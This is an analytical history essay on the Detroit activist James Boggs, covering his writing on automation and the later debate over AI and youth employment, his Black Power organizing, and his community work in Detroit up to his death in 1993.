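The historian Jason Resnikoff, author of *Labor's End*, doubts that automation released people from manual labor, as many in the mid-twentieth century believed. In an interview for the Reuther Library, he says it made human work more intense and stripped workers of protections and power. The history of the word gives his view some support. *The Robot Revolution That Never Came* (2022), a review of his book, traces it to D. S. Harder, a vice president at Ford, who used it in 1946. Ford set up an Automation Department the next year, but according to RealClearBooks' *The Automation Myth*, Harder's plans relied mainly on nineteenth-century technology for speeding up the line.

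Boggs supplied evidence for this view. He described companies making workers tend more of the old machines, a practice he called "man-o-mation", and he claimed that autoworkers now did in eight hours what had once taken twelve. Speed-up on that scale would let a company cut a third of its workforce without buying new machines. At Jefferson, it would reduce the machining workforce from 1,800 to 1,200, still twice the number at Trenton. So if Boggs's figures are right, new machinery must have mattered a good deal too.

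Boggs thought that no one could stop automation by refusing overtime or shortening the week, and that workers should stop organizing their struggle around work. If Resnikoff is right, many workers were losing their jobs because managers controlled the pace of work, and a union could fight that control. Resnikoff, who gave a paper on Boggs in 2016, has since extended his argument to artificial intelligence. In *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress*, an interview with Checa, he urges workers not to accept AI at work as inevitable. Boggs would have accepted the machines and fought over who received the proceeds.

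Recent payroll research describes a group somewhat like the outsiders. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month through June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11 percent since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. This was mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they fired more, much as Boggs had expected companies not to replace older workers who retired. But young people were finding work in other occupations, which he thought would be impossible. The economists found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread job loss across the economy. They do not claim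 that AI caused the gap, which began partly before the technology spread and shrinks when they account for education.

### Readers and the Triple Revolution

Most readers who wrote to Boggs in 1963 were enthusiastic. Demand for the double issue was so strong that *Monthly Review* reprinted it as a one-dollar paperback. Wyndham Mortimer, one of the UAW's founders, told Boggs the book was the best thing to happen to the union since the sit-down strikes.

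The editors had sent a copy to the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote on August 20, eight days before the March on Washington, that he was "greatly impressed" by its "power and insight". Russell and Boggs corresponded for several months about the march, whether nonviolence worked, the divisions in the civil rights movement, and how automation was changing the way American workers thought.

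The actor Ossie Davis said the book left him feeling born again. He and his wife, the actress Ruby Dee, bought copies and mailed them to civil rights leaders, including Martin Luther King and Malcolm X. Davis told this story at Boggs's memorial service thirty years later, and Ward finds no direct evidence that any of the national leaders read the book.

Few publications reviewed the book. The most prominent review, by the poet A. B. Spellman in *The Nation* in June 1964, also covered Robert Williams's *Negroes with Guns* and gave Williams most of the space. In *Soulbook*, a Black radical quarterly in California, Ernie Allen and Kenn Freeman praised Boggs's account of the union but found his solution to automation "tinged with ambivalence". The complaint was reasonable, since Boggs had proposed weekly checks and then said that checks were not enough. The book appeared in French, Italian, Spanish,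 Japanese, Catalan and Portuguese. Boggs also began to receive invitations to speak. In September 1963 alone, they came from Princeton, McGill University in Montreal, a community group in Toledo and a forum at Town Hall in New York.

In 1964 Ferry organized the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, and Boggs joined it. The three revolutions were in cybernation, weaponry and human rights. In March the members sent President Johnson a statement arguing that cybernation was breaking the link between jobs and income, and that the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. Boggs had made the same case the year before. But the statement also proposed a public works program, which he had dismissed in his book as a gimmick. The committee asked the government to manage the change, whereas Boggs had expected the outsiders to force it.

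President Johnson's commission on automation rejected the forecast in 1966. Its members concluded that technology eliminates particular jobs but not work in general. They blamed high unemployment mainly on slow growth in demand, but still recommended a minimum income.

### "The Negro and Cybernation"

Boggs applied his argument to Black Americans in an essay for the Institute for Cybercultural Research's *The Evolving Society* (1966), the proceedings of a conference on automation. He wrote that white Americans had always treated Black people as scavengers, leaving them the jobs, houses, neighborhoods and schools they no longer wanted. Machinery had not changed this, because each new invention had needed more labor. In the eighteenth century, tobacco planters were running out of work for enslaved people, and some whites talked of sending them back to Africa. Then the cotton gin created an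 enormous demand for slaves. Later, industry hired Black workers last, usually in wartime, and put them in the foundries and furnace rooms, which allowed white workers to move up from those jobs.

Boggs argued that cybernation was now removing the bottom jobs, so Black workers were "on the outside rather than on the inside". Those who found work were mostly going into teaching, social work and government offices. Employers had raised the requirements even there, so a Black typist in the civil service now needed two years of college for a job that white typists had once got with a high school education. Whites were moving into scientific and technical work, which he predicted computers would eventually take over as well.

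Boggs wrote that if a company could build equipment to replace most of General Motors' workers, whether it worked would be a technical question, but how those workers would then live would be a political one. He concluded that Black Americans would have a large part in answering the political question, because some would hold the public jobs in which he thought people would make the important decisions about society. Those without any work would also have a part, because they would have the strongest political needs and the least to lose, and employers could no longer control them through their jobs.

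The economic half of the argument was partly wrong. Businesses created a new bottom layer of jobs in cleaning, care, food service and security, much as Huberman and Sweezy's foreword had implied. But racial inequality persisted. In 1963, unemployment was 10.8 percent among nonwhite workers and 5.0 percent among white workers. In January 2015, it was 10.3 percent among Black workers and 4.9 percent among white workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

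The political half has less support. Teachers and social workers carry out policy but rarely decide it. The number of Black elected officials did rise, from about 1,500 in 1970 to about 9,000 in 2000, but the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and the growth of Black majorities in many cities explain this better than exclusion from industry does. Many of these officials ran cities and school boards, which had little control over what machines companies bought.

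Losing a job doesn't usually push people into politics either. The political scientist Steven Rosenstone found in *Economic Adversity and Voter Turnout* (1982) that unemployed Americans were less likely to vote because they had more urgent things to worry about. Voting is a narrow measure of political action, and Boggs had revolution in mind, but people without work or money also find it hard to keep an organization going.

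In *Lessons from James Boggs*, Haiphong (2014) applies Boggs's ideas to present-day automation and summarizes his advice to workers as making "politics" instead of "things". Some of Boggs's closest readers in Detroit did both. Dan Georgakas, who belonged to the city's radical circles, believed that almost everyone on the executive committee of the League of Revolutionary Black Workers had read *The American Revolution*. The carmakers had hired large numbers of young Black workers during the mid-1960s boom, and from 1968 the League's founders organized them inside the plants, where a strike could still stop production.

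## Black Power, later books and community work in Detroit, 1963–1993

Several of the League's founders belonged to UHURU, a radical student group in Detroit named after the Swahili word for "freedom", before they began organizing in the plants. Boggs was then in his forties and trying to build Black political organizations outside the plants. Young radicals came to his house on Field Street to argue with him about how to build them.

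He had made the case for such organizations in March 1963, in a review of *The Negro Revolt* by Louis Lomax, a Black journalist who advised Black Americans to stay allied with white liberals. Boggs replied that Black voters in the North already decided who became mayor and police commissioner, but kept putting white men in office and then asking them for things. He thought a Black mayor of Detroit, Chicago or Philadelphia would be as natural as an Irish mayor had once been in Boston. No major American city had yet elected a Black mayor. Detroit did so in 1973, and Chicago and Philadelphia in 1983.

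### Three attempts at an organization

In November 1963 Boggs chaired the Grassroots Leadership Conference in Detroit, and Grace Lee Boggs was its secretary. Older civil rights leaders were planning a northern conference and wanted to keep Black nationalists out. In protest, the Reverend Albert Cleage, a militant Detroit minister, broke with them and helped organize the Grassroots conference for the same weekend. Malcolm X gave the speech there now known as "Message to the Grassroots", in which he said that people make revolutions to win land, not a seat at a lunch counter.

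The Boggses then worked for the Freedom Now Party, an all-Black party that Grace Lee Boggs helped get onto the Michigan ballot in 1964. It ran candidates for every statewide office. Cleage, its candidate for governor, received fewer than 5,000 of more than three million votes. The Boggses admitted the poor result but thought the party had spread the idea of independent Black political action.

On May 1, 1965, activists from several radical groups met in the Boggses' basement and founded the Organization for Black Power. They adopted a statement describing the police in Black neighborhoods as an occupying force that Black residents paid for but did not control. They wanted to organize the city as the unions had organized the factories in the 1930s.

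The Boggs Center dates the couple's call for Black Power in Detroit to 1962. Whichever year is right, the call came well before Stokely Carmichael made the phrase famous on a march through Mississippi in June 1966, though his group, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), came to the idea mainly through its own organizing in the South. The Detroit group did not last long, and its main product was an essay.

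### "The City Is the Black Man's Land"

The Boggses published the essay in *Monthly Review* in April 1966. They began with a forecast from unnamed population experts that Black Americans would be the majority in fifty of the country's largest cities by 1970. They argued that Irish, Polish and Italian Americans had each taken over city governments when their numbers allowed, and that Black Americans were next in line. But they expected white officials and unions to resist by redrawing boundaries, clearing Black neighborhoods or appointing "safe" Black officials.

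The Boggses also had an economic reason for choosing the city. If machines were making unskilled labor unnecessary, the useful work left would be in teaching, health, transport and welfare, and city governments ran most of those services. While many Black Power activists wanted Black people to control Black neighborhoods, the Boggses wanted them to govern whole cities, including the white residents.

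The Boggses wanted a Black city government to use the newest technology to end manual labor and to give everyone a decent living without requiring them to work. They knew no mayor could do this alone, because it meant taking industry from its owners. They described the cities as beachheads from which a movement could fight the national government, and they wanted armed groups ready to defend the cities. They wrote that elections were useful for teaching people about power, but that no one had ever won a revolution through a parliament.

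The forecast of fifty cities was far too high. In the 1970 census, only four cities of more than 100,000 people had Black majorities: Washington, Newark, Gary and Atlanta. Detroit was about 44 percent Black in 1970 and 63 percent in 1980, so the Boggses were right that their own city would become majority Black but expected it too soon.

Detroit is also the best test of what a Black city government could do. In 1973 its voters elected Coleman Young, a former union organizer, as mayor. He abolished STRESS, a police decoy unit whose officers had killed twenty people in thirty months, and hired many more Black officers. Both were real responses to the complaint about the police in the 1965 statement. But he could not keep the factories in Detroit. The population fell from 1.5 million in 1970 to just over a million in 1990, when a third of residents were poor.

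The Boggses could say they had predicted this, since they had written that a city could not change the economy by itself. But they missed that the Black majority would come about largely because white residents and employers were leaving and taking their taxes with them. They had dismissed metropolitan government, which would have joined the city to its suburbs, as a trick to keep white people in power. It might well have kept them in power, but it would also have let Detroit tax the people and businesses that had moved out.

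### 1967 and 1968

On July 23, 1967, police raided an illegal bar on Detroit's Twelfth Street, and the uprising that followed lasted five days. Forty-three people died, thirty of them killed by police and soldiers. In the *Detroit News*, Louis Lomax, whose book Boggs had harshly criticized four years earlier, named the six people he considered most responsible for Black Power activity in the city: the Boggses, Cleage, the brothers Milton and Richard Henry, and the bookseller Ed Vaughn. The Boggses were in California during the uprising and had no part in starting or directing it.

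That spring *Liberator* magazine had published his essay "Black Power: A Scientific Concept Whose Time Has Come". Boggs based the case for Black Power on the way the country had developed, with each group of white immigrants rising on the backs of Black workers, and not on any claim that Black people were morally better than others. He ridiculed white radicals who took the slogan "black and white, unite and fight" into Black neighborhoods but would not have dared to use it in white ones. He also predicted that the stronger the Black revolt became, the more likely white workers were to accept revolutionary change. Evidence against this prediction came in 1972, when George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama, won Michigan's Democratic presidential primary during a fight over school busing.

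Boggs left Chrysler in 1968. That June an Italian publisher brought him to speak to students in several cities, and he and his wife, Grace Lee Boggs, went on to Paris, just after the student and worker revolt there. They then spent a week in Guinea with Kwame Nkrumah, whom Grace had known since 1945. Nkrumah had been Ghana's first president until the army overthrew him in 1966. The three talked about Africa and the United States, and the couple and Nkrumah kept writing to each other until he died in 1972.

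The Dodge Revolutionary Union Movement also began in 1968, and in 1969 it and similar groups in other plants formed the League of Revolutionary Black Workers. Boggs did not organize the League, although he knew and taught some of the people who did. King (2017), in *Introduction to Boggs*, quotes the activist Muhammad Ahmad recalling discussions of revolutionary strategy and tactics at the Boggs home, and lists John Watson, Luke Tripp, John Williams and General Baker among the younger activists involved. Ward told Abowd that Boggs was "something of a mentor" to Baker, but that their experiences and political projects then diverged.

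Boggs and the League differed most over where to fight. Boggs had decided that a revolution could no longer start in the factory, while the League's members wanted to stop production and hoped eventually for a national general strike. Mullen names Maoism and Marxism as the League's main influences. Boggs still admired its members, and wrote that these young workers expected more than earlier generations had dreamed of. He probably influenced them more as a teacher and an example in the early 1960s than as a strategist later.

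### A party for the revolution

Boggs had spent the 1950s in a group that believed workers would make the revolution without a party to lead them. The uprisings changed his mind, because they showed that people could disrupt the country without an organization but that little changed afterward.

In *Manifesto for a Black Revolutionary Party*, dated February 21, 1969, the fourth anniversary of Malcolm X's assassination, Boggs called for a small, disciplined, all-Black party of "cold, sober revolutionaries". Its members would lead fights over schools, housing, welfare and the police, seeking control of each institution as well as better treatment. A neighborhood that ran its own schools would control their budgets and buildings, which he saw as an urban version of the territory guerrillas held in other countries. Once in power, the party would make medical care and public transport free, guarantee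 everyone a living and let workers elect their managers.

*Racism and the Class Struggle* (1970) collects Boggs's essays and speeches from 1963 on. In the last essay he argued that the United States was overdeveloped economically and underdeveloped politically. In his view, Americans could put a man on the moon but had no practice in deciding together what to use their technology for. He thought nationalism had given Black people unity and pride, but that a movement had to go beyond it because the problems of Black Americans came from the same system as everyone else's.

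The book also includes his April 1969 speech against "black capitalism", the idea that Black-owned business would free Black communities. Boggs said that Black capitalists would have to exploit Black workers, since they had nobody else beneath them, and could never catch up with white firms. He proposed that communities take over vacant and neglected land through eminent domain, the government's power to force the sale of property for public use. Cities had been using this power to clear Black neighborhoods.

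Boggs's main example of a failed party was the Black Panthers. He respected them as the first serious attempt to organize young people on the street. But according to King, he thought they had borrowed from Mao without asking what suited the United States, and had grown so fast that the leaders were following their recruits. King cites later historians who judge the Panthers more favorably and see their community programs as a form of political education. Boggs also gave too little weight to the government's role in the Panthers' failure. In April 1976, the month he wrote a new introduction to the *Manifesto*, a Senate committee described the FBI's long secret campaign to break up the Panthers and turn other groups against them.

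In 1969 Boggs expected Black street youth to be the main force of the revolution. Seven years later, in that introduction, he wrote that they had "degenerated into a mob of individualists" who preyed on one another and their neighbors. He blamed the lack of a revolutionary party. A skeptical reader of his 1963 book might also have expected this outcome, because he had never explained how people without jobs would organize.

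### Rebellion and revolution

The Boggses worked out the distinction between rebellion and revolution in lectures at Wayne State in 1970 and then in *Revolution and Evolution in the Twentieth Century* (1974). In a rebellion, they wrote, oppressed people stand up and show everyone that their situation has become intolerable. This can permanently change how people see one another. But rebels are reacting to what others have done to them. They begin by believing they can change things and usually end by saying what the people in charge ought to do. In a revolution, people take responsibility for running society themselves and have to become capable of it.

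The book compares revolutions in Russia, China, Vietnam and Africa, and the Boggses concluded that Americans could not copy any of them. Those revolutions took place in poor countries whose people needed more food, land and industry. The United States already had plenty, some of it at the expense of poor countries. An American revolution would therefore be the first to require most people to make material sacrifices.

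This is hard to reconcile with the *Manifesto*, in which Boggs had promised everyone the goods they needed. The two positions are consistent if he meant that everyone should have enough and most Americans should have less. But many of the people he hoped would lead the revolution were poor, and he gave them little reason to join a movement for living on less.

*Conversations in Maine* (1978) came from talks that James and Grace Lee Boggs had with their old comrades Freddy and Lyman Paine, whom they visited on Sutton Island every summer from 1968. The four thought that American radicals had spent too much time on how to take power and too little on how people should live once they had it. They wanted Americans to see themselves as citizens with responsibilities as well as victims with rights.

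Marxist readers have criticized this turn. King thinks the couple's humanism drifted into "a politics of personal development" and also finds their faith in a vanguard party unsatisfactory. Mullen's objection that they dismissed class struggle during militant years also applies here.

Ward gives the best reply on the Boggses' behalf in his interview with Abowd. They had helped bring about Black political power in Detroit, and the experience convinced them that winning power was necessary but not enough. Boggs said similarly in a 1978 speech that the system had absorbed millions of Black Americans into party politics, universities and welfare offices without changing its aims. This is a good argument for caring about people's values but a weaker one for giving up on workers, because workers had not taken power in Detroit or anywhere else in the country.

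Black nationalists had a different reason to object. By 1976 Boggs was writing that there could be no Black revolution in the United States, "but only an American revolution", and he dismissed plans to return to Africa or take over a few southern states as fantasies. The second plan was that of his old allies the Henry brothers, who had founded the Republic of New Africa in 1968. They could have quoted his own review of Lomax against him, where he wrote that the Black struggle was in no sense an effort to salvage American society. Boggs argued that Black people had built the country and could not free themselves without changing all its institutions. This argument is persuasive about the economy, but it doesn't explain why white Americans would accept Black leadership of the whole country.

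### NOAR

After several years of study groups in Detroit and Philadelphia, the Boggses and their associates formally organized the National Organization for an American Revolution (NOAR) in 1978. It was open to people of all races but emphasized training Black Americans and other people of color as leaders. Members held forums, ran local campaigns and wrote pamphlets, including *Change Yourself to Change the World*. They believed that people had to fight their own selfishness and materialism while fighting the corporations.

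In a 1979 speech Boggs went further and argued that racism still existed but was no longer the main contradiction in American society. He was impressed by how many Black professionals had moved to the suburbs and adopted what he considered white middle-class values. But Black unemployment was still about twice the white rate, and Detroit's suburbs were overwhelmingly white, so he was generalizing from a fairly small group.

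NOAR trained its members well but fell apart between 1983 and 1985, and many of them, including the Boggses, found the collapse painful. Part of the difficulty was that, as Ward told Abowd, the couple were for the first time trying to make a revolution without a large social movement around them. In September 1984 Boggs wrote to friends proposing a new movement and asking them to issue the call for it before the presidential election, so that nobody would think it depended on the result.

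### Save Our Sons and Daughters

Boggs's new work was much more local. After her sixteen-year-old son was shot and killed in the summer of 1986, Clementine Barfield of Detroit began meeting with other bereaved mothers, and early in 1987 they founded Save Our Sons and Daughters (SOSAD). Two thousand people came to a memorial that February for the 43 children killed in the city the year before. Boggs noted that two hundred young people came to the next meeting, but by April only about a hundred people were still attending. He thought community work always went this way and that the few who stayed had to carry on until others joined.

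Grace Lee Boggs edited the SOSAD newsletter, and James Boggs wrote a regular column for it. The couple also joined marches against crack houses with WE-PROS (We the People Reclaim Our Streets), a network of neighborhood groups. In September 1990 about fifty of their neighbors planted a tree for three small children who had died in a firebombing on Field Street.

In his columns Boggs told readers to stop blaming everything on racism, to make fathers support their children and to give bored teenagers useful work. A conservative politician could have said some of this, but Boggs also blamed the corporations for leaving, called for a national health service and did not think good behavior would bring the jobs back. He also romanticized the past. He remembered Alabama for its close families and hardworking children, but he had left at eighteen because there was no future for him there.

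### How Detroiters could make a living

In 1988 Mayor Young proposed legalizing casinos, which he said would bring 50,000 to 80,000 jobs. Voters had already rejected the idea twice. Boggs joined the opposition, and on June 24 he gave a speech explaining what the city could do instead.

He began with Young's record, pointing out that the city had demolished 1,500 homes in the Poletown neighborhood to make room for a General Motors plant, on the promise of 6,000 jobs. According to Boggs, the plant had never employed more than 2,500 people. He concluded that large-scale industry was not coming back and that Detroiters should set up small businesses to supply one another. He suggested that they could fish the Great Lakes, make glass from Michigan sand for windows and greenhouses, grow food on vacant lots and open a bakery in every neighborhood. Every day he saw vans on the expressway bringing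 suburban carpenters and electricians to repair Detroit houses, and he wanted the community colleges to train the city's young people for that work.

The training proposal was the most practical, since customers were already paying for the repairs. He gave no estimate of costs, wages or the number of jobs for most of the others, and a neighborhood bakery depends on neighbors with money to spend. In a June 1991 column, "How Will We Make a Living?", he urged people to create their own jobs but again gave no figures. Detroiters later planted many gardens on vacant land, which have supplied food and brought neighbors together but have not replaced the factories.

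Voters rejected the casinos again in 1988. In April 1991 they also defeated a plan to give developers the site of Ford Auditorium on the riverfront. Boggs opposed the plan in the *Detroit Free Press* on the day of the vote, pointing out that downtown already had 46 vacant office buildings. Michigan voters nevertheless approved three Detroit casinos in 1996, and the city tore the auditorium down in 2011. The casinos have employed thousands of people, not tens of thousands, so Boggs was right to distrust the mayor's number. But they have also paid the city well over $100 million a year in taxes, which none of the small businesses he proposed could have done.

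### Detroit Summer and after

Boggs learned in 1988 that he had bladder cancer, and doctors found a tumor in his lung in 1991. He kept working, and in 1992 he, Grace Lee Boggs and a few friends started Detroit Summer, modeled on the Freedom Summer of 1964, when northern students went to Mississippi to register Black voters. For three weeks, college students from around the country worked with Detroit teenagers to plant gardens, turn vacant lots into parks, fix houses and paint murals. In the evenings and between jobs they talked with older activists. Boggs hoped the program would give young people the sense of citizenship he had admired in SNCC.

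In March 1993, frail and on oxygen, Boggs told a SOSAD workshop that ideas were "life and death questions" and that people should struggle over them. He died at home on July 22, 1993, at 74.

Detroit Summer continued into the 2000s. In 1995 friends of the couple founded the James and Grace Lee Boggs Center to Nurture Community Leadership, based in the Field Street house. The center publishes a biography of James Boggs and a list of his writings on its website, and Ward has served on its board. Grace Lee Boggs kept organizing and writing until shortly before her death in 2015.

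In 2013 a group of Detroit educators opened a charter school named after James and Grace Lee Boggs. Mullen considers Grace's support for it the kind of reformist politics the couple would have criticized when they were younger. This criticism has some merit, because charter schools take students and money from the city's public system, which the *Manifesto* had urged Black communities to take over. But the school's founders built its teaching around the neighborhood, and James had argued in 1988 that schools should prepare children to improve their community instead of leaving it.
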